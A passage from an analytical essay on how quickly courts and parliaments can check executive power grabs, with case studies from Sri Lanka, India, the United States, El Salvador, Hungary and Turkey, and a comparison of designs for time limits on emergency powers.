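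Courts can also rule faster when the law is clear. Sri Lanka had amended its constitution in 2015 so that the president could not dissolve parliament in its first four and a half years unless two-thirds of the members asked. The judges had little to investigate, since nobody disputed when parliament was elected or that it had not asked to be dissolved. All seven judges found against the president, as Centre for Policy Alternatives' *CPA Statement on Supreme Court Decision on Proclamation Dissolving Parliament* (2018) noted. Gomez (2019), in *The Courts Respond to Executive Tyranny in Sri Lanka*, credits the same amendment with making the courts more independent. It is much harder to rule quickly on whether a threat to the country is real, especially if the evidence is secret.

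Some legal systems set deadlines for these rulings. Sri Lanka's constitution gives the Supreme Court two months to decide petitions about fundamental rights, and the court took 34 days. South Korea's Constitutional Court has 180 days to rule on an impeachment and took 111 days to rule on Yoon's. Courts often treat such deadlines as guidance rather than binding rules.

Judges can also shorten the procedure. In the steel case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. Et Al. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court took the dispute before the appeals court had decided it and set the argument for 12 May. The challenge brought in London also skipped the appeals court. Pakistan's judges announced their decision in a short order and published the full reasons three months later. Writing the decision can still take months. The American justices decided the steel case 20 days after the argument, but took 107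 days to decide the tariff case in 2026.

Appeals can delay a final ruling and also undo the protection plaintiffs won in lower courts, as happened in India. Late on 25 June 1975, the president declared an emergency on the advice of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, and police began arresting her opponents that night. Two days later, the president suspended the right to ask a court to protect personal liberty. Prisoners sued anyway, and nine high courts agreed to hear them. These courts were quicker than the Supreme Court and more willing to protect the prisoners. The government appealed, and on 28 April 1976, ten months after the emergency began, the Supreme Court ruled by four votes to one that nobody could challenge a detention while the president's order stood.

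### The United States in 2025 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions in the First Hundred Days of the Second Trump Administration* (2025) lists 25 cases in which federal trial judges blocked a policy for the whole country. The list includes ten executive orders. The fastest block came 3 days after the order was signed, the slowest came after 50 days, and the median was about four weeks. The list leaves out orders that no judge blocked, so these times are weak evidence of how long an average challenge takes.

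The three-day case concerned birthright citizenship. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered officials to stop recognising as citizens certain children born in the United States to foreign parents. The order would have applied only to children born at least 30 days later, so the judge stopped it before it affected anyone. A president trying to act before the courts could rule would have left out that delay.

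Above the Law's *Rule By Lawsuit* (2025), an analysis by Adam Feldman, covers 327 trial-court cases against executive orders up to mid-August 2025. Courts blocked the order or an agency's action under it, at least in part, in 232 (85%) of the 274 cases with a clear outcome. Republican appointees ruled against the administration in about 77% of cases and Democratic appointees in about 88%. Plaintiffs choose which orders to challenge and where to sue, so the 85% figure overstates how often a randomly chosen order would fail. Many of the rulings were also provisional.

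On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* that trial judges probably have no authority to block a policy for everyone, through a universal injunction, when a narrower order would give the people who sued complete relief. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, warned of a "zone of lawlessness" for people who had not sued.

The practical effect has been smaller than that. According to Reason's *Nationwide Injunctions, a Crucial Check on Presidential Power, Are Not Dead Yet* (2026), a judge blocked the birthright order nationwide again barely two weeks later, this time through a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The order did not take effect in between because the Supreme Court had kept it on hold for 30 days. Sohoni (2026) lists several other routes the ruling left open, including the statute that lets courts set aside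 agency decisions, and calls the ruling's overall effect hard to estimate.

The best attempt at an estimate is the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026). It found 34 cases with nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it, so the monthly rate fell by about 80%. But Trump also signed fewer executive orders, and the number of injunctions per 100 orders fell only from about 21 to about 15. This comparison is rough because many injunctions concern other kinds of policy. In 14 of the original 34 cases, the injunction was still in force a year later. A court canceled the injunction partly because of *CASA* in only one case.

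Arnold & Porter's *Challenging Federal Government Actions After Trump v. CASA* (2025) predicts that the ruling's limit on nationwide injunctions will matter most for presidential orders that take effect without agency action, because the Administrative Procedure Act may not cover them. A decree closing an institution would be such an order, so the remaining gap probably covers the orders most useful for seizing power. Plaintiffs would then depend on class actions, which can be fast. In a single day, 15 March 2025, a judge provisionally certified a class of Venezuelans facing deportation and barred their removal.

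The limit may also keep a case away from the Supreme Court. If a government loses every case, but each ruling protects only the people who sued, it can decline to appeal and keep applying the policy to everyone else. The Congressional Research Service reports that the justices raised this possibility in the birthright case. The government's lawyer promised that the government would appeal, and it did.

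#### Getting American orders obeyed

The order of 15 March also shows that a same-day ruling can have little effect. Planes carrying some of the Venezuelans went on to El Salvador. The government argued that it had not broken the written order because the planes had already left American airspace. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: El Salvador* (2026), the United States sent 252 Venezuelans to a Salvadoran prison that spring, and they stayed there until July. The Supreme Court cancelled the order in April, ruling that the men should have sued where they were held.

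In another case, a judge ordered the government on 13 February 2025 to stop withholding foreign aid. The plaintiffs said the government had not complied, and a week later the judge issued a second order to enforce the first. The Supreme Court refused to block the second order but later suspended a further injunction in the case.

Even without open defiance, a government can slow a court down by losing the judges' trust, because they then have to ask for documents and witnesses, which takes time they may not have in an emergency. American judges normally presume that officials act properly and tell the truth in court. In February 2026, a federal judge in New Jersey wrote that this presumption had been "undeniably eroded". Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* collects this remark and several others like it.

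#### The emergency tariffs

The tariff case took far longer. On 2 April 2025 Trump declared the trade deficit an emergency and imposed tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He used a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not specifically mention tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Court of International Trade ruled against the tariffs on 28 May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling. Importers kept paying until the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three.

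In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), two small companies lost an injunction they had won in an ordinary federal court, even though the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed with them about the law. The Court held that only the trade court could hear cases like theirs.

A slow judgment did less harm in the tariff case than it would have in India, because the government can repay money. On 4 March 2026 the trade court ordered it to repay some of the tariffs. Nobody can give a prisoner back ten months, so the argument for an interim order is much stronger when people are in jail. It is also stronger when the measure changes who holds power, since the new holders may prevent anyone from ever reversing it.

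### Replacing the judges first

A leader who expects to lose in court can remove the judges first. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed the five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber on 1 May 2021, the first day it controlled the Legislative Assembly. The Supreme Court had made Bukele back down in February 2020. In June 2020 the Constitutional Chamber annulled several of the country's pandemic measures, according to *The Mass Removal of Constitutional Judges in El Salvador* (Hernández, 2021), and the Assembly gave these rulings as its reason for dismissing the judges.

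*Bukele's Legislative Assembly Ousts Supreme Court Magistrates and Attorney General* (Alvarado, Arauz and Lazo, 2021) describes how El Salvador's Assembly replaced five Supreme Court judges in one evening. The majority switched off the opposition's microphones and let one opposition member speak shortly before 19:30. It then dismissed the judges with 64 of 84 votes, without hearing them. The constitution required the Assembly to choose replacements from a list of 30 candidates drawn up by a judicial council. Instead, the majority party's leader in the chamber read out five names that even his own members had not known, and the Assembly approved them after a five-minute break.

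Half an hour after the vote, the dismissed judges ruled it unconstitutional without being asked, but the ruling made no difference. At 21:35 a police officer told the guards at the Supreme Court to keep the old judges out, and one guard replied that he could not enforce the order. Shortly before 23:00 other police escorted the new judges inside. The takeover probably became irreversible during those 85 minutes. By 00:30 the police were taking over the attorney general's office as well.

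El Salvador's judges did not survive their dismissal as Guatemala's had in 1993, partly because Bukele was far more popular than Serrano and his party had just won a landslide. El Salvador's dismissal also looked more lawful, because the constitution lets two-thirds of the Assembly remove judges. Hernández objects that the constitution also requires a cause laid down by law, and that no such law existed. I think the appointment of replacements mattered too, or at least made it easier to stop obeying the dismissed judges.

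Guatemalan officers had to choose between the court and President Serrano because he had no replacement judges ready, while Salvadoran officers could obey both their president and the replacement judges on the court.

The party had made little secret of its plan. According to Hernández, it campaigned on "house cleaning" and won its majority 62 days before the vote to dismiss the judges. A rule that a dismissal takes effect only after a hearing might have given the judges days instead of minutes, though an Assembly that ignored the rule on nominations could have ignored that one too. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights agreed to consider the dismissed judges' complaint only on 2 September 2025, according to El Salvador Now's *IACHR Admits Petition Against El Salvador Over Ouster of Constitutional Chamber Justices* (2025).

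A leader can gain more from controlling a court than from closing it. Within months, the new judges allowed Bukele to run again despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025). He won in 2024, and in July 2025 the Assembly abolished presidential term limits.

### Do courts always come too late?

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2011) that courts and legislatures cannot really restrain a modern president, least of all in an emergency. According to a review in The Austrian, they cite the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who argued the national government's side in the Prussian case of 1932, for the claim that legislatures and courts "come too late". On their account, policy changes faster in a crisis than judges can follow. Judges have to wait for a case and know less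 than the executive, and by the time they are ready to rule, undoing the measure may be dangerous or pointless, so they mostly defer. In Posner and Vermeule's view, politics restrains presidents, who need to keep the support of voters and allies.

In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner complains that many readers took the book to mean that presidents have unlimited power and that this is good. He had co-written an article arguing that a court might block Trump's border wall. The book's claim is therefore about how much law restrains presidents in general, and a few presidential defeats in court do not refute it.

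Courts have sometimes ruled on power grabs within days, so the claim that they act "too late" is not literally true. Judges restored Pakistan's assembly in four days and suspended the dissolution of Sri Lanka's parliament in four, and an American judge blocked the birthright citizenship order in three. The case over President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is a better test of the claim, because the United States was at war and Truman said that a strike would endanger its soldiers. He still lost within eight weeks and returned the mills.

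Posner and Vermeule could reasonably reply that courts may win quickly only against leaders who are already politically weak. Khan had lost his majority, Johnson did not have one, Sirisena faced a hostile parliament, and Truman was deeply unpopular. Gandhi and Bukele were much stronger, and the courts did not stop them.

The American cases of 2025 fit that reply less well. Trump had just won an election and his party controlled Congress, but Republican-appointed judges still ruled against him in most of the decided cases. The government also obeyed many of these rulings, although it could physically have ignored them. Mortenson, in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, points out that many legal rules work only because the people they bind choose to comply. That is a weakness, but it does not make the rules useless. Still, most of the blocked orders dealt with grants, immigration or federal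 jobs, and a president might give way on those but fight much harder to stay in office.

### Accuracy and authority

Two justices, Harold Burton and Felix Frankfurter, voted against taking the steel case before the appeals court had considered it, because they thought a sound result mattered more than a quick one. The Court's ruling has held up well, even though the justices in the majority disagreed about their reasons and each wrote a separate opinion. Chief Justice John Roberts quoted one of those opinions in the tariff case 74 years later, for its warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

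India's judges took more than five times as long, and their own court overruled the decision in 2017. The one dissenter, Hans Raj Khanna, was passed over for chief justice the January after the ruling. These are only two cases, but they suggest that accuracy depends more on judges' willingness to oppose the government than on how long they take.

The 34 early American injunctions have also held up fairly well. A year after *CASA*, higher courts had suspended two and cancelled five, one of those with both sides' consent. That is about a fifth of the total, though most of the cases were still open and more injunctions may be suspended or cancelled.

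Haste probably harms a court more when its judges split, as Russia's did in 1993, than when they are unanimous, as they were in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Britain. An interim order is less risky because the judges only have to keep things as they are for now. In the steel case, the Supreme Court let the government keep the mills but forbade it to change the workers' pay or conditions before the judgment, so neither side could use the wait to settle the dispute for itself.

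A court may have to act again to get even a unanimous ruling obeyed. Pakistan's Supreme Court had ordered the no-confidence vote for 9 April 2022, but the speaker let the debate run into the night. Close to midnight, staff opened the court building so that the judges could sit. The speaker resigned, another member took the chair, and the assembly voted Khan out.

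## Time limits and parliamentary votes on emergency powers

A government that rules by decree usually gains from every day that judges or members of parliament take to stop it. A constitution can reverse this advantage with an expiry rule, which ends emergency powers on a fixed date unless somebody renews them. The first expiry date is often the end of a ratification window, the period in which parliament must approve the emergency or it lapses. Opponents then don't have to assemble a majority quickly, because the powers end if nobody acts. Soldiers and police still have to stop using the powers on that date, so expiry rules help most against a leader who wants to look lawful.

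### Four designs

President Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in the Philippines in September 1972. The 1935 constitution allowed this in case of invasion or rebellion and set no time limit. Congress never sat again under that constitution, and Marcos kept martial law in force until January 1981.

Filipinos adopted a new constitution in 1987, a year after driving Marcos out. It kept the same grounds for martial law but added limits, and Inquirer's *IN THE KNOW* (2016) lists most of them. The president has 48 hours to report to Congress. The two chambers, voting jointly, can revoke martial law by a majority of all their members, and the president cannot overrule them. Martial law ends after 60 days unless Congress extends it. Any citizen can ask the Supreme Court to check whether the facts justify it, and the court has 30 days to rule. The president can also suspend habeas corpus, the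 right to have a court review a detention, but the authorities must then release anyone they have not charged within three days of arrest, according to Martial Law Museum's *Martial Law in the New Constitution*.

These limits had their main test in May 2017, when President Rodrigo Duterte declared martial law in the southern region of Mindanao after Islamist militants attacked the city of Marawi. The Supreme Court upheld the declaration within the 30 days. Congress then extended martial law three times, twice for a year, which it could do because the constitution caps only the first period. Martial law lasted until the end of 2019, more than two years after the army retook Marawi. But Congress continued to meet throughout, and Duterte left office when his term ended.

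South Africa's rules are stricter. Under section 37 of its constitution, which Acts Online reproduces, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and no extension can exceed three months. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and every later one needs 60%. In an assembly of 400, those thresholds are 201 and 240 votes, so 161 members can block any later extension by voting no or being absent. The Assembly must also hold a public debate before each vote, according to the fuller text in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 2*.

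When COVID arrived, however, the South African government avoided section 37. It declared a national state of disaster under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in the Assembly. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. A strict procedure may therefore achieve little if the government can use a laxer one.

Article 16 of the French constitution sets no time limit on the president's emergency powers. The president can take whatever measures the circumstances demand if there is a grave and immediate threat to, for example, the country's institutions or territory, and the constitutional authorities can no longer function properly. Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic (1958)* (1958) lists those the president must consult first, including the prime minister and the Constitutional Council, but none of them has to agree. Charles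 de Gaulle used these powers in April 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until late September.

The Assemblée nationale's *Constitution of 4 October 1958* (1958) includes a July 2008 revision that added two reviews. After 30 days, the speaker of either chamber, 60 deputies or 60 senators can ask the Constitutional Council whether the conditions for the powers still hold. After 60 days, the Council must examine this without being asked, and it can do so again at any time after that. Under these rules, de Gaulle would have faced the first review in late May 1961 and the second in late June. But the Council gives only a public opinion, and the article does not end the powers if that opinion goes against the president. Tunisia's 30-day review was weaker still because the court meant to carry it out did not exist.

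Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year unless the president renews it. The president can do this without Congress, so delay favours the president. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a vote of both chambers, which the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in 1983, and Congress now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so 34 of the 100 senators can keep an emergency in force. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives' vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short.

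The act requires a House committee to report on such a resolution within 15 calendar days, to stop party leaders from keeping it from a vote. In March 2025 the House majority avoided this deadline for one of Trump's tariff emergencies by voting that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days.

| Design | If parliament does nothing | What it takes to end the powers early or block a renewal |
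|---|---|---|
| South Africa, section 37 | Powers lapse on day 21 | Half the members at the first vote, just over 40% later |
| Philippines, 1987 | Powers continue to day 60, then lapse | A majority of all members to revoke them early |
| France, Article 16 | Powers continue | No vote; the Constitutional Council gives an opinion |
| United States, 1976 act | Powers continue if the president renews them each year | Two-thirds of both chambers, after a veto |

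### Ackerman's rising majorities

In 2004 the American law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of emergency powers harder to pass than the last. He thought a terrorist attack on a stable democracy was unlikely to bring down the state, and he worried more that a frightened public would let the government keep its new powers. *This Is Not a War* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the danger as permanent and widespread destruction of fundamental rights.

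One of Ackerman's models was ancient Rome, where a consul could appoint a dictator in a crisis but could not choose himself, and the dictator had to leave office within six months. By Ackerman's account, Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years and none broke the time limit. A modern country can't easily replace its prime minister in the middle of a crisis, so Ackerman would leave the leader in office and put the time limit on the emergency powers.

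The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature was sitting, or two weeks if it was not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. Extending it by two months would require 60% of the vote, a further two months 70%, and any later extension 80%. The table is based on a legislature of 100 members who all vote, and a first approval lasting two months.

| Vote | Approximate deadline | Votes needed to continue | Votes needed to stop it |
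|---|---|---|---|
| First | Day 7 | 51 | 50 |
| Second | Day 68 | 60 | 41 |
| Third | Day 129 | 70 | 31 |
| Fourth and later, every two months | Day 190 onwards | 80 | 21 |

A government with 55 reliable votes would lose its powers after about 68 days, and one with 65 would lose them after about 129. It couldn't avoid this by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one the next day, because the threshold would fall as slowly as it had risen, from 80% to 70% after two months and so on.

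Ackerman expects the rule to have effects well before the 80% vote. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Members who fear looking soft on terrorism can vote yes once or twice and then vote no. To keep members informed, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and require the government to show them all its documents.

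Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, attack the readiness to set aside the ordinary constitution in times of danger. Ackerman himself takes seriously the related worry that officials with an emergency procedure will start calling middling crises emergencies. This objection matters most in the United States, whose constitution says very little about emergencies. Most other countries already have emergency provisions, so they have to choose between better and worse procedures.

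*Self-Defeating Proposals* (Vermeule 2011) argues that if legislators panic as badly as Ackerman fears, they are unlikely to adopt his scheme or to keep it after the next attack. The problem is worst if the scheme is an ordinary statute, since a bare majority could repeal it.

A minority could also abuse its veto. Twenty-one members out of 100 could end powers that the country needed, or demand something unrelated in exchange for their votes. Ackerman thinks that repeated devastating attacks would still produce 80% majorities. That seems plausible for bombings, but less so for a pandemic, where parties may disagree about how serious the danger is.

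### El Salvador's monthly renewals

El Salvador's constitution limits a suspension of rights to 30 days. It allows an extension "for an equal period" if the circumstances continue, which could be read as permitting only one extension. The Legislative Assembly first approved the current state of exception on 27 March 2022, after a surge of more than 80 killings. In November 2026 it approved the 57th renewal, which runs until 27 December, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). The state of exception will then have lasted four years and nine months.

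The official justification makes it hard to see when the emergency could end. News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026) reports that the previous renewal was meant to preserve the gains in security, and counts 1,351 days without a homicide since Bukele took office. The first vote was justified by a rise in killings, but the renewals are now justified by the lack of them. Many Salvadorans feel safer, which is one reason the measure is popular. Under the constitution, however, renewal depends on whether the original circumstances continue, and nobody independent of Bukele decides whether they do. His party's majority votes on the renewals, and the judges it appointed in 2021 have not stopped them.

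Requiring a larger majority would not help now, because the October renewal passed with 57 votes in a 60-seat Assembly. That is 95%, well above Ackerman's highest threshold of 80%. A larger majority requirement might have helped earlier. The first vote, in March 2022, won 67 of the 84 seats the Assembly had until 2024, one short of 80%. If Bukele had not gained another vote, Ackerman's rule would have ended the emergency after about six months.

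### Hungary's law without an end date

Hungary's government declared a "state of danger", a form of emergency, on 11 March 2020 because of COVID. At the time, its emergency decrees lapsed after 15 days unless parliament agreed to extend them. On 30 March parliament agreed in advance to extend them for as long as the state of danger lasted, and the government decided when it ended. Parliament could still withdraw its consent, but the decrees no longer lapsed after 15 days if it did nothing.

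According to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026), a minister, Gergely Gulyás, promised that the emergency would "end sooner than in most European countries". The government ended it that June but declared another in November, after a break of 140 days according to Telex's *They announced the end of the special legal order five years ago* (2025). In 2022 it gave the war in Ukraine as a new reason.

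The notorious open-ended law was therefore in force for less than three months. Later authorisations had end dates, but parliament kept extending them for five and a half years. The open-ended law was still dangerous because it did not require the government to stop in June. But adding end dates made little difference while Orbán's coalition held two-thirds of the seats. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2023), a human rights group, argues that the changes of spring 2020 let the government override any act of parliament once it had declared a state of danger.

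Hungary's government issued more than a thousand emergency decrees, many of them unrelated to the stated emergency, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026). One, in June 2025, forbade banks to remove cash machines. The Constitutional Court considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the measure. Parliament also turned many of the decrees into ordinary acts so that they would remain in force after the emergency ended.

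Telex's *Hungarian Parliament extends state of danger until next May* (2025) reports that parliament voted 127 to 56 in October 2025 for a last extension, to 13 May 2026. The 69% of votes cast in favour would have been enough under South Africa's rule but fell just short of Ackerman's 70% test, so his rule might have ended the emergency after about four months. However, a government with two-thirds of the seats could have amended the constitution to remove any such rule. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary to tighten emergency powers as constitutional changes take effect* describes new rules from January 2026 that require a two-thirds majority and a fixed period. According to eucrim's *Hungary* (2026), the Helsinki Committee replied that a vote in parliament does not restrain a government that already controls two-thirds of it.

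The state of danger ended in May 2026 because Orbán had lost the April election. His successor's government extended a separate emergency over migration, in force since 2016, to the end of December, even though the conditions that could justify it no longer exist, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026).

### Do strict rules make countries less safe?

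To test the usual argument against strict limits, that more people will die in a real emergency, Bjørnskov and Voigt compared countries after natural disasters, which strike regardless of how a constitution is written. Allowing for the severity of each disaster, they found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency, and that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare one.

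The first result surprised Bjørnskov and Voigt, because emergency powers are supposed to help governments save lives. They find it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. But countries that give their executives more power may also differ in other ways, such as having worse hospitals or more corruption, and a comparison across countries can't fully rule out that these differences explain the result. The study at least weakens the claim that governments must be unconstrained to act quickly, but it provides less guidance on whether 21 days is better than 60.

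### Choices for a drafter

The first period of emergency powers only has to be long enough for parliament to meet. South Korea's National Assembly met in under three hours, although it was already in session. Ackerman's one or two weeks seems long enough for most countries. The 60 days allowed in the Philippines looks too long, since Hitler went from his appointment to the Enabling Act in 52. Later periods need a cap as well, or parliament can follow a short first period with a year-long extension like the one the Philippine Congress approved for Mindanao.

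Emergency powers should lapse unless parliament votes to extend them. A right to revoke them, like the one Article 77 gives South Korea's National Assembly, is a useful addition because members can use it on the first night. But it is a poor substitute for automatic lapse, because a leader can block the vote by keeping members out of the chamber. If a constitution requires judges to confirm that the danger still exists, the powers should also lapse when no judges are in office to do so, a rule Tunisia lacked when it had no such judges.

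A voting threshold restrains a government only if the government and its allies hold too few seats to meet it alone, and their number of seats changes at every election. The best argument for rising majorities is therefore that a drafter does not have to guess the right figure in advance. It is safer to set the threshold as a share of all members than of those present. The Enabling Act won 82.5% of the votes cast but only 68.6% of the whole Reichstag, so Ackerman's top threshold would have stopped it only if it applied to all members. Changing the emergency clause should also require at least as large a majority as the highest one the clause itself requires. Otherwise a government can change the clause first, as Hungary's could have done.

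The hardest case is a parliament that cannot meet to vote on extending emergency powers. If the powers lapse without a vote, an invader could take away the government's legal authority to respond by bombing the chamber. If the powers continue, a leader has a reason to keep parliament closed.

One way to prevent delay is to take the decision to convene the legislature away from the president. Members of the Philippine Congress must assemble within 24 hours of a declaration of martial law, without waiting for a summons. Another article of the same constitution, in the Supreme Court E-Library, requires Congress to convene at ten in the morning on the third day after the presidency and vice-presidency both fall vacant. South Africa's separate rule for war leaves the summons to the president but discourages delay. The *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), published by Acts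 Online, gives the president seven days to summon a parliament that is not sitting, and the declaration lapses unless parliament approves it in time.

Germany's present constitution lets a joint committee act for parliament if the country is attacked from abroad and parliament cannot assemble. The committee is drawn from both chambers and includes no government ministers. A few dozen people can meet almost anywhere, but they are easier to arrest or intimidate than several hundred. A cautious drafter might let such a committee approve one short extension of emergency powers, perhaps two weeks, and require the full parliament to approve anything longer.

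## Turkey after July 2016: prepared lists and mass detention

A time limit on emergency powers does little to restrain a government that acts before the limit applies. Part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow the government on 15 July 2016. The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July, but by then the authorities had suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors, and police were arresting them.

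The slow step in a purge is choosing whom to remove, because doing it with any care requires information about each person. Officials draw up a prepared list in secret before the event that triggers its use, so only the orders and arrests remain. Police already had lists of Communists when the Reichstag burned in 1933, and witnesses described a much shorter arrest list in Seoul in 2024.

### From the coup to the mass dismissals

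More than 8,000 soldiers took part in the coup attempt. They bombed parliament, held the chief of the general staff hostage and fired on demonstrators, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). More than 250 people died. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called his supporters into the streets by video call, and the attempt soon collapsed. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) cites a state news agency report that the government regained control in about three hours, but *FETÖ'nün darbe girişiminin üzerinden 10 yıl geçti*, by the state broadcaster's TRT Haber, gives 21 hours.

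The government blamed the coup attempt on the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania, who denied it. Gülen had been Erdoğan's ally until they fell out in 2013, and his followers held many posts in the police, the courts and the schools. Officials call the movement FETÖ, the "Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation".

On 16 July the council that appoints and supervises Turkey's judges issued its list of 2,745 names. The media published versions of it that day and police began arresting the people on it, according to Human Rights Watch (2016). The bodies that might have reviewed the purge were among the first to lose members. The council expelled five of its own 22 members, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Coup attempt shakes up Turkish judiciary with big shift, detentions reported*, and police detained two judges of the Constitutional Court.

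| Date | Days since 15 July 2016 | What the authorities had done |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2016 | 1 | Suspended 2,745 judges and prosecutors |
| 18 July 2016 | 3 | Arrested more than 6,000 people and suspended 8,777 officials |
| 20 July 2016 | 5 | Declared a state of emergency |
| 22 July 2016 | 7 | Suspended, detained or opened investigations of about 60,000 people |
| 23 July 2016 | 8 | Closed 1,125 associations, 104 foundations and 19 trade unions |
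| 25 July 2016 | 10 | Appointed 342 new members of the two highest appeal courts |
| 17 August 2016 | 33 | Detained about 40,000 people and removed about 80,000 from their posts |
| 1 September 2016 | 48 | Dismissed 50,875 civil servants by a single decree |
| 18 July 2018 | 733 | Lifted the emergency after seven renewals |

Some of the preparation was public. On 1 July, two weeks before the coup attempt, parliament passed a law restructuring the two appeal courts. Erdoğan approved it on 23 July, and the council filled the new seats two days later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *342 new members appointed to top judicial bodies*.

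The emergency was still in force in April 2017, when voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that replaced parliamentary government with a powerful presidency. According to Kurier's *Zehn Jahre nach dem Putsch in der Türkei* (2026), the emergency opened the way for these changes.

Turkut and Yıldız report that emergency decrees had dismissed 125,678 public employees by the time the state of emergency ended, more than 14 for every soldier who took part in the coup attempt. Those dismissed included 13,682 members of the armed forces, which continued to dismiss people afterwards and had removed 21,650 in total by April 2021. *Top court*, published by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an outlet close to the Gülen movement, reports that 4,424 judges and prosecutors were dismissed and 2,431 jailed.

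The Justice Ministry's figures for July 2026, in Memleket's *FETÖ ile Mücadelede 10 Yıl*, cover 720,580 people whom the authorities had investigated or prosecuted. About 84,000 of those cases were still open. Courts had convicted 127,102 people and acquitted almost as many, 124,861. Prosecutors had dropped the cases of another 373,642. Trials over the coup night itself produced only 4,891 prison sentences.

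Arresting soldiers who had just bombed parliament was legitimate, and few observers doubt that Gülen's followers had built a network inside the state. But the authorities also removed thousands of judges without hearing them, ruled by decree and changed the constitution before anyone could review what they had done. These actions fit the definition of a power seizure, even though Erdoğan had won an election and survived a real coup attempt.

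### Did the lists exist before the coup?

Johannes Hahn, the EU commissioner responsible for Turkey's application to join, thought the lists had been prepared before the coup attempt. "It looks at least as if something has been prepared," he said on 18 July (Osborne, 2016). Turkey's foreign minister, Mevlüt Çavuşoğlu, strongly rejected the claim, according to Anadolu Agency.

The arithmetic supports Hahn's view. If officials had started from nothing and worked for a full 24 hours, they would have had about 31 seconds for each of the 2,745 names, too little time to find out whether a judge had helped plan a coup. The International Commission of Jurists objected at the time, in *Turkey*, that no evidence supported the alleged links between the judges and the attempt.

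In its own defence, the government comes close to conceding the point. The Turkish Consulate General in Houston's *Information on Recent Investigations&Prosecutions in Turkey after FETO Terrorist Coup Attempt* says the authorities were already trying to identify members of the Gülen movement before July 2016. They had a motive, because the government believed that the prosecutors who opened investigations against it in December 2013 were Gülenists. Turkey's National Security Council warned about the movement from February 2014 and was calling it a terrorist organisation by May 2016.

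Military lists may be even older. Cihat Yaycı, the rear admiral who designed the scoring system for officers, said in an interview that he had begun work on it seven or eight years before the coup attempt. A former member of his office told Turkut and Yıldız about lists that showed officers' pre-2016 ranks and included some officers who were already dead. Both sources have an interest in the story, since Yaycı gets credit for foresight and his former colleague was purged and is in exile, but they agree about the timing even though their interests are opposed.

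The state therefore almost certainly had files naming suspected Gülenists well before the coup. Officials had probably already turned the file on judges into a list they could use at short notice, though this is not proven. A copy of the list dated before 15 July would prove it, but Hahn did not produce one.

The government may have meant to use the lists even without a coup, so they do not show that it staged the coup or let it happen, which one of the dismissed officers suspects. Many people expected suspected Gülenists to be forced out at the army's annual promotions meeting in August 2016, which is a common explanation of why the plotters moved in July. If that explanation is right, preparing a list is also risky for the government, because people who learn they are on it have a reason to strike first.

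### How officials chose people

For civilians, officials combined about eleven criteria. Many covered things that had been legal and ordinary at the time, such as depositing money in Bank Asya, which had ties to the movement, or sending a child to a school that the government later closed. Officials also counted newspaper subscriptions, trade union posts, social media contacts, and information from colleagues and neighbours.

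The most important evidence came from ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that anyone could download from app stores until early 2016. Turkish intelligence accessed the app's server in Lithuania early that year and was sharing data with the police by May, according to the European Court of Human Rights. Officials quoted in DW's *Turkey seeks arrest of 189 judges, prosecutors* dated the first decryption to after May 2015. By either account, the authorities had the data before the coup.

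To link the ByLock server to named people, analysts identified its nine internet addresses, searched Turkish providers' records for connections to them, and matched each connection to a phone or broadband subscriber. But a connection does not prove that anyone opened the app. In March 2017 the list had 129,862 users. In December the authorities removed 11,480, about 9%, after discovering that a different app, Purple Brain, had directed their devices to the server without their knowledge. This correction came almost 16 months after the mass dismissals of September 2016, and it covered only one known kind of mistake, so the true error rate was probably higher.

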